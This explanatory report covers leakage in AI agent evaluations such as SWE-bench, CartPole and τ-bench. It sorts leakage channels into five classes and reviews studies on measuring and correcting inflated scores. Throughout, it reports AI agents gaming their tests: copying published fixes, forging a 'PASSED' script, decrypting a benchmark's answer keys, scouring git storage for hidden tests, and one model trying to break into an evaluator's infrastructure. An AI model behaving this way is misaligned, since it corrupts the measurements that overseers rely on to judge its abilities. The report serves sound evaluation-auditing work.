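# Leakage in agent evaluations: types, detection and correction

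## What leakage is and what an agent evaluation consists of

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI system carries out a task through a series of actions, and a program or a judge scores the result. The system may be a language model that edits code and runs commands, or a policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained by reinforcement learning to control a simulated robot. People usually take the score as evidence of what the system would do elsewhere, for example in a company's own code. The evaluation leaks when something that would be absent there, such as a file of answers the system can read, raises the score.

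The concept of leakage comes from predictive modelling. A predictive model learns from a training set how to infer a target variable, such as a diagnosis, from features such as age and blood pressure. Researchers then measure its accuracy on a test set of cases it has not seen. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as "a spurious relationship between the independent variables and the target variable" that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. This relationship does not exist in the population that the scientific claim is about, so the measured accuracy is usually too high.

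### The eight types

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage and keep a running list of affected studies on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page. Four of the types are failures to keep training and test data apart. With *no test set*, the researcher scores the model on its training data, so a model that has only memorised its examples looks accurate. The list includes a 2001 review of family-relations research in which all 15 papers had this fault. In *joint pre-processing*, the researcher prepares the training and test data together. For example, if the researcher oversamples a rare class by adding copies or near-copies of its members before splitting the data, material generated from a training case ends up in the test set. In *joint feature selection*, the researcher uses all of the data to pick the most predictive variables,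 so the test data influences the choice of model. A review of genomics found this in 23 of 41 papers. *Duplicates* are records that appear in both the training and test sets, as happened in a toxicology study on the list.

*Illegitimate features* are a separate type of leakage. One study of hypertension used whether the patient was taking anti-hypertensive drugs as a feature in its model. A doctor assessing a new patient would not have that information, and having it would make the prediction trivial. Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide this type because, they argue, deciding which features are legitimate requires knowledge of the particular field.

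In the remaining three types, the test set does not represent the cases that the claim is about. *Temporal leakage* affects forecasts. If a researcher shuffles yearly data on civil wars before splitting them, the model can learn from later years and then be tested on earlier ones. *Dependent samples* arise when training and test cases share a source. A histopathology study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but its test set contained further observations of patients already in the training set. *Biased sampling* leaves part of the population out of the test set, as in a study of autism diagnosis that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest. Earlier writers had not counted biased sampling as leakage, but Kapoor and Narayanan do because it has the same cause as the other types and the same effect on the score.

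Whether these are leaks depends on the claim being tested. Having observations of the same patient in both the training and test sets is a leak if the claim is about new patients, but not if it is about a population with the same dependence, such as future visits by patients already in the training data.

### How common leakage is and how much it matters

The published survey draws on 22 earlier reviews from 17 fields that found 294 affected papers in total. The preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 20 reviews and 329 affected papers. A recount probably explains much of the drop, since the preprint's total included all 62 papers in one radiology review and the running list now includes 16. By May 2024 that list had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 affected papers. These totals don't show what share of papers is affected.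 Kapoor and Narayanan call their survey a lower bound, because fields use different words for the same errors, which prevents a systematic search, and because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan studied how leakage affects conclusions in research on predicting civil war. Of the 124 papers their search returned, 12 predicted civil war, tested the predictions on separate data and shared their complete code and data. They found errors in four of the 12, the only four that claimed that complex models such as random forests (collections of many decision trees) outperform logistic regression, a much older statistical method. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. In a 2019 paper by Wang, the best complex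 model reached 0.94 and the best logistic regression 0.80. Correcting the errors changed these figures to 0.82 and 0.81, which reduced the complex model's advantage from 0.14 to 0.01.

The leakage in three of the four papers originated in one of them, by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016). Over 95% of the values in their test set were missing. They filled the gaps with a procedure that had access to both the training data and the test set's labels, war or peace, so the filled-in values contained information about the answers. When Kapoor and Narayanan replaced it with a procedure fitted on the training data alone, the random forest's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.64, below the 0.68 of one of the logistic regressions. They also simulated the error with a single predictor and found that the more values they deleted before filling the gaps, the more accurate the model appeared.

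The leak raised the scores of the simple models, but it raised those of the complex models more, which changed the ranking of the methods. The faulty procedure had concentrated the filled-in values for peace in a narrow range, which a random forest can pick out but a logistic regression cannot. Nobody could have found the four errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan found them by examining the code and data, although they argue that a 21-question form for authors, the model info sheet, would have exposed each one.

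The eight types differ widely in their effects. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran 28 experiments on up to 2,047 tabular datasets. Each experiment compared a clean procedure with one that differed from it by a single leak. Fitting a scaler or a similar pre-processing step on all of the data never raised AUC by more than 0.005. Choosing among several models by their test scores raised it by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random seeds by 0.045. Duplicates raised scores most for decision trees, because they memorise individual cases most readily.

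Joint pre-processing did much more damage in the civil-war papers because it passed more information between the training and test data. A scaler fitted on all of the data passes on little more than an average, whereas Muchlinski and colleagues' procedure used the labels and filled in nearly the whole test set. The type of leakage is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error in a given case. Roth's figures also come from tables of independent records, and he leaves open whether they apply to text or images, let alone to agents.

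### The parts of an agent evaluation

An agent evaluation has five parts. The *agent* is the system that takes actions. The *environment* is everything the agent can observe or change during a run, such as a simulator, a website, or a container (an isolated software environment) that holds a code repository. The *harness* is the code that sets up tasks, runs the agent, resets the environment and calls the scorer. The *scorer* is the program, test suite or model judge that turns a run into a score. The *transcript* is the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in one run.

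Terminology varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the scorer a grader and a single run a trial. It also separates the evaluation harness from the agent harness, or scaffold, which passes inputs to the model and carries out its tool calls. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional tasks, makes the same distinction. It is simplest to count the scaffold as part of the agent and use "harness" only for the evaluation harness.

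Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench by turning old bug reports from public software projects into coding tasks. They began with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) in 12 Python projects. They kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

One of these tasks, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces, concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The issue text reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. A run goes roughly as follows:

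1. The harness starts a container with the project's code as it stood before the repair, and gives the agent the issue text. It does not show the agent the tests.
2. The agent searches the code, opens files, reproduces the crash and edits the faulty function. The transcript records each command and its result. Codebases in SWE-bench average about 3,000 files outside the tests, and the original repairs changed about 33 lines on average, so much of the work lies in finding the place.
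3. When the agent stops, the harness applies its edits to the codebase as a patch and calls the scorer, which here is a set of tests.
4. One test checks that `kernS` now turns the text into the right mathematical expression. It failed before the original repair and has to pass now. Other tests passed before the repair and must still pass, which guards against damage elsewhere.
5. If every test passes, the task counts as resolved. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

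The tests check the state of the code at the end of the run, not what the agent reported about it. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a booking agent. The agent may say at the end of the transcript that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

An agent's score reflects both the model and its scaffold. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 resolved 2.7% of the tasks in a smaller version of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, treats the model, harness, permissions and budget as a single evaluated configuration.

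SWE-bench shows the parts of an agent evaluation clearly, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that its human-checked version no longer gives a meaningful signal of coding ability, and that about 30% of the tasks in a successor, SWE-bench Pro, are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests so strict that they reject correct solutions, which lowers scores. Others have tests so thin that incomplete repairs pass, which raises them. Only faults that raise the score can count as leakage, so an evaluation can be badly flawed without leaking.

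**A reinforcement-learning episode.** Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding it for the results of its actions. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes an interface that many reinforcement-learning environments follow, with two central operations. `reset` draws a starting state *s* from a distribution μ and returns an observation drawn from *O*(*s*). `step` takes an action *a*, draws the next state *s*′ from *T*(*s*, *a*), and returns a new observation drawn from *O*(*s*′) together with a reward *r* = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). The agent receives the observation but not the state, which may contain much more information.

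In CartPole, a standard beginner's environment, the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. It observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, `reset` draws each of these values at random between −0.05 and 0.05. At every step the agent pushes the cart left or right and receives a reward of 1. The episode terminates if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart reaches the edge of the display. Otherwise a time limit cuts it off after 500 steps, which Gymnasium calls truncation. The return is the sum of the rewards, so it cannot exceed 500. A policy that would have dropped the pole at step 501 therefore has the same return as one that would have balanced it indefinitely.

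This setup has the same five parts. The agent is the trained policy, and the environment is the simulator. The harness is a short loop that calls `reset` and `step`, usually over many episodes, and averages the returns. The scorer is the reward function together with the sum of the rewards in each episode, and the transcript is the sequence of observations, actions and rewards. The reward function runs inside the simulator that the agent interacts with, whereas the SymPy tests run only after the agent has stopped.

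### Where the older catalogue comes under strain

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote about models that receive a fixed table and return predictions. Agents differ from these models in three ways. This report groups the three together, although the literature on agent evaluation mostly treats them separately.

*The agent chooses its inputs.* With a predictive model, an auditor can check whether each input column would be available in practice. SWE-bench at first allowed a similar check, because Jimenez and colleagues selected the files that each model saw. Claude 2, the best model at the time, resolved 1.96% of the issues when a keyword search picked the files, and 4.8% when given exactly the files that the original fix changed. They presented the higher figure as an analysis rather than the main result, since an engineer may not know in advance which files need changing. Current agents look for the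 files themselves, often with a command line and sometimes with internet access. An auditor can list in advance what such an agent could read, but can only learn what it did read from the run itself, and this may differ between runs.

*The agent's actions change the environment.* A model that only makes predictions leaves the test set unchanged. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts these stateless models with agents, which keep state, use tools and work in loops. If the harness doesn't restore everything a run changed, the next run starts from a different state. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the record of a project's past changes) left by earlier trials. Of the eight types of leakage, dependent samples come closest to this problem. The difference is that the evaluation itself created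 the dependence between Anthropic's trials, whereas two samples from one patient are dependent before any test is run.

*The agent may reach the scorer.* In predictive modelling, the researcher's code compares the predictions with the labels after the model has finished, so the model cannot interfere with the scoring. An agent that can write files may be able to change the tests, or the data that the tests read. *Terminal Agents* cites an audit in which 16% of the tasks across five command-line benchmarks were open to reward hacking, which means earning the score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. The figure counts tasks that an agent could exploit, not runs in which one did. Reward hacking violates what *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calls outcome validity, the condition that a positive evaluation result is equivalent to success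 at the task. The eight types of leakage assume that this condition holds, since in each of them the score is calculated correctly and the fault lies in the data or their preparation.

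## Stating the claim and sorting the ways a score can leak

An agent asked to fix an old bug can sometimes pass by finding the fix that the project's developers have already published. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks come from past changes to real software projects. An AI auditor read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that the agent had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out in 63% of its successful runs. The agent usually found the merged change or the repaired file on the web and copied it almost word for word, but sometimes it took the fix from the git history that came with the task.

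Whether these passes are leakage depends on what people take the score to measure. One company might read it as evidence that the agent *can derive fixes for new bugs*. New bugs have no published fix, so the agent gets help from the web in the test that it won't have at work, and the score leaks. Another company runs old versions of open-source libraries, and its engineers look for an existing fix before they write one. It might only want to know whether the agent *can resolve issues with normal web access*. An agent that finds the fix has then done the job, and the same runs contain no leak.

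Some paths count as leaks under both claims. In Jain's study, one agent found a web page that mirrored the benchmark and exposed the hidden tests and the reference solution, a resource that engineers don't have at work.

The claim about web access can also fail because of the choice of tasks, even when web access is legitimate. The benchmark's makers build tasks of this kind from merged changes, so every task has a published fix. If only one in five of the company's own issues has one, a score that the agent earned largely by retrieving fixes will overstate how well it would do on those issues.

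### Writing down the claim conditions

An auditor therefore has to write the claim down before calling anything a leak. The most important part is the *claim conditions*, meaning the information and tools an agent would have, and the effects it could have, in the situation people take the score to describe. For the claim about new bugs, the information would include the bug report, the code and its history up to the day of the report, and public documentation. It would exclude later versions of the code and any tests that developers wrote for the fix. The tools might be a command line, a package manager and a web browser. The agent could edit the codebase and install packages, but not alter the tests used to judge its work or the program that runs them.

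Evaluators differ on whether to give agents internet access. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group runs the benchmark of that name without network access and deletes all git history later than the original issue. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) let agents use the internet on the same benchmark so they could install packages. OpenAI's model o3 used this access to read newer versions of the code it was supposed to fix. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows internet access in cybersecurity tests because a capable human attacker would have it.

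The claim conditions have to state which tools an agent may use and what it may use them to find. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, for example, counts searching the internet for a task's solution as cheating.

CAISI uses the term *solution contamination* for cases where an agent solves a task with information beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what the realistic setting would offer. These two standards can differ. For example, Epoch AI doesn't intend its agents to read online documentation, but working engineers read it every day. Its score therefore describes an agent that works offline. Reading documentation would be a leak under a claim about offline work, but not under one about ordinary engineering. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators agree on what agents may use in each benchmark, so that their scores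 are easier to compare.

### Measuring inflation

A *channel* is one concrete path by which leakage happens, such as a readable answer file. Its *inflation* is the difference it makes to the expected score:

inflation(*c*) = E[score | *c* open] − E[score | *c* closed]

Everything else stays at the claim conditions. E is the average over tasks and repeated runs. A channel leaks if it lies outside the claim conditions and its inflation is above zero.

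How much leakage inflates a score depends on the agent as well as the evaluation. Jain reran SWE-bench Pro after blocking access to the git history and most of the internet. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point, but Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5, made by Jain's company, Cursor, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. An auditor who had tested only Opus 4.6 would have thought these channels had little effect on scores.

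If the claim is about new bugs, these drops may also overstate how much leakage inflated the scores. Jain's stricter setup allowed connections only to package registries, so it blocked documentation as well as the published fixes. To match the claim exactly, an evaluator would have to block only the fixes and leave the rest of the web available, which is much harder.

Counting the passes in which an agent used a leak usually gives a larger number than measuring how far its score falls when the leak is closed. In Jain's study, the 63% of Opus 4.8's successes that used a leak amounted to about 55 points of its score, but closing the channels lowered the score by only 14. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. Anthropic removed the leaks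 from 11 problems on which Claude Opus 4.6 had encountered leaked answers and reran them, and the model still got 8 right. In all three cases the agent could apparently have solved between two thirds and three quarters of the affected tasks without the leak. The true share may be somewhat higher, because evaluators selected tasks the agent had already passed once, and it would have failed some of them on a second attempt by chance.

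An evaluation's result can depend heavily on how affected runs are scored. METR (2026), an organisation that tests leading AI models, estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in the time a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted detected cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those runs, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement, and none of them shows what the model would have done with the channels closed. Counting every such run as a failure assumes that the model could never have solved the task honestly, and discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

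When a score leaks through several channels, the total inflation may not equal the sum of what each channel would add alone. Suppose an agent solves 50% of tasks by its own work, and the fix for every task is both on the web and in the git history. With access to either source, it scores 80%. With access to both, it still scores 80%, because it needs to find each fix only once. The two channels together therefore inflate the score by 30 points, the same as either one alone. An auditor who closed only the web would see no change and might conclude that web access was harmless. Agents do sometimes switch like this. Dan and colleagues saw some agents that had lost network access forge software dependencies instead.

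Adding up the separate effects of each channel can also underestimate their combined effect. Suppose one channel shows an agent where the hidden tests are, and another lets it write to any file whose location it knows. Neither raises the score alone, but together they do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that some flaws are harmless alone but exploitable in chains. For example, open internet access doesn't help an agent if the web contains nothing useful.

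Let *v*(*S*) be the expected score when the channels in *S* are open and all others are closed. The total inflation from channels *a* and *b* is *v*({*a*, *b*}) − *v*(∅). It equals the sum of their separate inflations only if opening *b* adds the same amount whether or not *a* is already open, that is, if *v*({*a*, *b*}) − *v*({*a*}) = *v*({*b*}) − *v*(∅).

### Five classes of leakage

Once the claim conditions are fixed, an auditor can sort leakage channels by how they arise. The table below adapts the eight types that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. The division into five classes is new, although the individual problems are well known.

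| Class | Original types | What is new with agents | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between development and test | No test set; joint pre-processing; joint feature selection; duplicates | Development includes vast training text, practice environments, and the tuning of prompts and scaffolds | Information flows to the agent before the run | A model memorised the published fix during training |
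| Test tasks that misrepresent the claim | Temporal leakage; dependent samples; biased sampling | Each task is a whole environment, so its software, tools and time limits can be unrepresentative too | Neither: the selection of tasks raises the score | Every test bug has a published fix, but few of a company's own bugs do |
| Privileged state | Illegitimate features | The agent can go looking for the facts during the run | Information flows to the agent | CAISI found that agents could open a configuration file containing the answer to a hacking challenge |
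| Reward channels | None | The agent can reach the scorer or its feedback | Both: the agent reads the scoring or influences it | Dan and colleagues got a passing score by replacing Python with a script that prints "PASSED" |
| Side effects | None (dependent samples come closest) | Runs and the harness change the environment | Influence flows from one run or the harness, and may reach another run as information | The KernelBench harness left correct results in graphics-card memory, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* |

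Overlap, unrepresentative tasks and privileged state are only extensions of the old types of leakage. An auditor looking for overlap still asks whether test material entered development, but development now includes training data that few outsiders can inspect. Overlap is also harder to distinguish from temporal leakage, because a language model whose training data includes code from after a bug was fixed has probably seen the fix itself as well as other later information. Privileged state is the equivalent of an illegitimate feature for an agent that isn't given a fixed list of features.

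Reward channels have no close precedent among the eight types, which all involve a correctly calculated score. The closest precedent comes from elsewhere in machine learning. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) describe how a researcher can overfit to a test set by repeatedly querying its score, without seeing any labels. Agents can receive far more than a score. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 60 reinforcement-learning environments returned the reference solution to the model in some form, usually through feedback text, the metadata of a tool result or an error message. One of them, SWE-rebench V2, returned the name and status of each hidden test after every failed submission.

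A side effect can come from the harness as well as from an earlier run. In KernelBench, where agents write programs for graphics cards, the harness computed the right answer and left it in memory. An agent's program could then get the answer by reading outside its own section of memory.

The same file can belong to different classes in different evaluations. For example, a git history that contains the fix is privileged state if it came with the task, but a side effect if an earlier run left it there. The distinction is useful because the evaluator has to clean the task's files only once in the first case, while the harness has to reset them after every run in the second.

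### Other ways of sorting the same faults

Other researchers have sorted benchmark faults by different principles. Wang and colleagues, who built the auditing tool BenchJack, treat them as security flaws. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* presents a checklist with two conditions, outcome validity and *task validity*. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort defects by the part of the benchmark that contains them. Their tool, BenchGuard, uses language models to compare those parts and find contradictions. The categories correspond roughly as follows.

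| Class | BenchJack | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | BenchGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between development and test | None | Task validity | None |
| Test tasks that misrepresent the claim | None | None | None |
| Privileged state | Answers shipped with the test; excessive permissions | Task validity | None |
| Reward channels | Isolation failure; remote code execution into the evaluator; LLM-judge prompt injection; weak string matching; evaluation logic gaps; trusting untrusted output; excessive permissions | Outcome validity | Evaluation |
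| Side effects | Isolation failure | Task validity | None |

BenchJack's classes describe what an agent could exploit during a run, so they concentrate on reward channels and leave out anything that went wrong before the run. The checklist is the broadest, but its two conditions apply to each task separately, and a set of individually valid tasks can still be easier than the work the claim is about. BenchGuard's other three categories (ground truth, instruction and environment) mostly cover errors that make valid solutions fail, which are not leakage.

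Some narrower schemes fit inside the five classes. Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into solution contamination and *grader gaming*, which correspond to privileged state and reward channels. *Glasseek* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, separates external leakage, where the agent retrieves benchmark answers online, from internal leakage, where it memorised them in training. Internal leakage is a form of overlap. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades what a search turns up: the benchmark's name or question identifiers, the source passage behind a question, or the question together with its answer. This usefully refines privileged state, since a page that only names the benchmark reveals much less than one with the answers.

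### Faults that lower the score

Many benchmark faults make agents look worse than they are. BenchGuard found a task whose instructions asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, while the evaluation script checked for the drugs' ordinary names. An agent that followed the instructions would fail. Broken tools and missing software also lower scores.

Faults that make correct solutions fail can be far more common than leaks. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro and classified each by its main problem. In 403, the problem was of a kind that makes correct solutions fail. Most of these had defects in the grading setup or the container, or tests for behaviour that the instructions never mentioned. In one, two agent setups followed the instructions and reported the name `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. Only 56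 tasks had problems of a kind that makes a task easier or lets incomplete solutions pass. In 22 of these, the instructions revealed part of the solution or the tests, and in 34 the tests did not cover part of the required change. One set of tests checked only how a new cache behaved when it failed, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed. The remaining 21 tasks had miscellaneous edits or no confirmed fault. These figures leave out weaknesses in the grading software that affected every task, such as the one the fake Python program exploited.

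An auditor needs to separate faults that lower a score from faults that raise it, because the two can cancel out. If broken tests take 10 points from an agent and a readable answer file adds 10, the score is right by accident, and repairing only the tests makes it 10 points too high. For the same reason, the change in an agent's score between an old and a repaired version of a benchmark doesn't measure how much leakage inflated the old score, since fixing the tests raises the score and closing the leaks lowers it.

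### Reward hacking without leakage, and leakage without reward hacking

Leakage is a property of an evaluation, whereas reward hacking is something an agent does. Either can occur without the other.

τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and some of its airline tasks contain requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that an agent which returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. The score was inflated, but an agent that does nothing can't be accused of exploiting anything. Likewise, an agent that receives the reference solution in an error message has not gone looking for it.

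*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which models look for leaked answers but gain nothing. Gui gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from the Linux kernel and two other large projects, after blocking the network and removing all later commits from the git history. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer. Some searched for later commits, some read git's raw storage for deleted ones, and some searched the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. There was nothing to find, so these attempts didn't inflate any scores. AISI describes a more extreme incident in a task that it had misconfigured and made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, but this reward hacking gained it nothing.

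Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents small prediction problems with a planted shortcut that raised the public test score but failed on hidden data. AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate varied widely between agents even though the leak was the same. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs logged no experiments. Among the runs that did log experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

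Definitions of cheating reflect this difference between setup and behaviour. AISI judges the agent's behaviour, defining cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, argues that for the validity of a measurement it matters only whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not whether the model knew or should have known that it did. An auditor looking for leakage needs NIST's approach, while AISI's is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with real work.

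Agents that build predictive models are a borderline case. *LeakBench* (2026) tests whether agents introduce classic leakage into clinical models, for instance by using information a doctor would not yet have when making the prediction. The agent is allowed to see all the data, and the evaluator works as its designers intended. The two catalogues apply at different levels. Kapoor and Narayanan's types describe the fault in the clinical model. If the benchmark rewards the agent for that model's inflated accuracy, the evaluation of the agent also has a leak, in its reward channel.

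### Is finding the answer a skill?

Researchers disagree about how to regard agents that find answers instead of working them out. Gui calls the behaviour a "learned shortcut" and denies that it is a sign of intelligence. Gui's explanation is that models pick up the habit in reinforcement-learning environments that contain the answer, then repeat it where no answer exists. Some evidence suggests this, as different models used similar sequences of commands and rarely looked for existing answers on easy problems. *Avalon-M1* adds some support because two of the training environments it examined, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, included git histories that contained the fix. But Gui did not examine how any of the tested models were trained, so the origin of the habit remains a hypothesis.

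One argument for treating retrieval as a skill is that in ordinary work, people want a bug fixed and don't mind where the fix came from. Jain accepts that in some evaluations broad access "may be part of the task", and prefers tests built from private code, where agents can use their tools normally without finding a published solution. Retrieval can also take considerable ability. The Decoder describes how Claude Opus 4.6, while taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, noticed a question's odd structure and worked out which benchmark it came from. It then found a copy of the encrypted answers, wrote code to decrypt them, and obtained all 1,266. The article calls this "not an alignment failure".

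That is impressive, but BrowseComp is supposed to measure a different ability. An agent can be very good at finding answer keys without being any better at finding facts that have no answer key. *Glasseek* takes the view that using any benchmark material may be acceptable in everyday life but undermines the evaluation. Counting loopholes as success can also make comparisons between models unfair. NIST points out that it puts a model that keeps to the intent of the instructions at a disadvantage to one that doesn't.

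Much of the disagreement comes from treating a question about the agent's conduct as a question about the score. Gui counts it as honest when a model reproduces a fix it remembers from training, or comes across one while browsing the git history with a routine command. That is a reasonable judgement of conduct. But if the score is meant to show how well the agent fixes new bugs, a remembered fix inflates it in the same way as one found on the web, because neither would be available for a new bug.

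## Checking for overlap with development and for unrepresentative tasks

If developers trained an agent on the test tasks, or adjusted its prompt until it passed them, its score is poor evidence of how it would do on new tasks. A score can also mislead when the agent has never seen the tasks, because they may be easier than the work people take the score to represent. A record of the run can show an agent fetching an answer from the web, but it may show no sign of either of these problems. An auditor therefore has to check how the developers built the agent and how the benchmark's makers chose the tasks.

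### How test tasks reach an agent in advance

Overlap through pretraining is the hardest to inspect, because outsiders can rarely see the vast collection of text from which a language model learns. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) points out that this text often includes the public code repositories from which SWE-bench takes its tasks. The training text may therefore include a task's bug report, its fix and the developers' discussion of both.

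In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to train and test an agent on the same levels of a game. Many games generate each level from a *seed*, a number that fixes everything random about it. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect with a simple platform game called CoinRun. They trained agents on fixed sets of levels, or on an unlimited supply, and then tested them on both familiar and new levels. These are the results for their smaller neural network:

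| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% |

An evaluation on the training levels would have ranked the worst agent first. The number of training levels needed depends on the game and the network. A larger network trained on 4,000 CoinRun levels solved 95.9% of new ones. In a maze game, however, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those but only 87.5% of new ones. Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier maze experiments in which random starting positions and random changes to the agent's actions often failed to prevent memorisation.

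*RLiD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and found that 107 of the 128 benchmark puzzles were also in the permitted training pool. The basic agent solved 84.8% of the benchmark, but only 74.6% of 1,024 other puzzles with no exact copy in the pool. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because excluding puzzles found in the pool leaves rarer ones, which may be harder. However, the new set still contained rotated and mirrored copies of training puzzles, so some overlap may have remained.

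Some developers deliberately train on a benchmark and take precautions. *PIPer* (2025) used one benchmark to train and evaluate a language model that sets up software environments. It trained the model on 228 repositories, held out another 96, also tested it on outside benchmarks, and found no strong sign of memorisation. For simulators, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends holding out whole scenarios, such as link failures in a network, as well as random seeds. A new seed may only produce another version of a scenario the agent has already trained on.

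Developers can also fit an agent to the test without training it. Each time they change the prompt or the scaffold in response to test results, they build some information about the test into the agent. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on 100 tasks, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. Chance gives each prompt's score a standard deviation of 5 points. If the results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average, so a developer who reports only that score overstates the prompt's success rate by about 8 points. Chen and colleagues logged test results every 10 to 25 rounds of training and acknowledged that this let them peek during development. They therefore reported the final version of each agent instead of the version with the best test score.

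Test tasks leak most directly when they are included in the prompt. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) evaluated several models on τ-bench's airline tasks with a scaffold from the benchmark's official repository. The scaffold loaded worked examples from a file and showed them to the model. After about $1,000 of runs, the researchers found through an automated analysis of the transcripts that the file contained real tasks from the test set. They discarded all the results for that scaffold and did not measure how much the examples had raised the scores. Anyone else who used the official scaffold with that file would have had the same leak.

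### Tasks that misrepresent the claim

Benchmarks often draw many tasks from a few sources. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks from one popular project and 40% of tasks from other code. If the popular project supplies 60% of a benchmark's tasks, the agent scores 64%. At a company where only 10% of the work resembles that project, the same agent would solve 44% of tasks.

Tasks from one source also tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. Survey statisticians use this approximation for the effective number of tasks:

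*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *m* is the number from each source, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 repositories, about 42 each. If ρ were 0.1 and the tasks were evenly spread, they would estimate the score about as precisely as 99 independent tasks. The correlation makes the score less certain, but doesn't by itself make it too high.

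A benchmark's makers may also keep only the tasks that an earlier model failed, so that the test stays hard. This distorts comparisons with that model. Suppose agents A and B can each solve 50 of 100 tasks, including 25 that both solve. If the makers remove every task A solved, B solves 25 of the remaining 50. B's score is still 50%, but A's falls to 0%, so B looks better although the two are equally capable. Comparing them on all 100 tasks corrects this leak.

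### Forecasting questions about the past

The clearest cases of temporal leakage come from forecasting. Waiting for events to happen takes months or years, so researchers often use a *backtest*, in which they ask a model to forecast from a past date and score its answers against what has happened since. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways later information can reach the forecast.

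The choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher puts the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could only be known by 2025 if it was no. A model that knows the date of the test can infer this without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. They propose including a question only if researchers could have verified any of its possible answers by the time they build the test.

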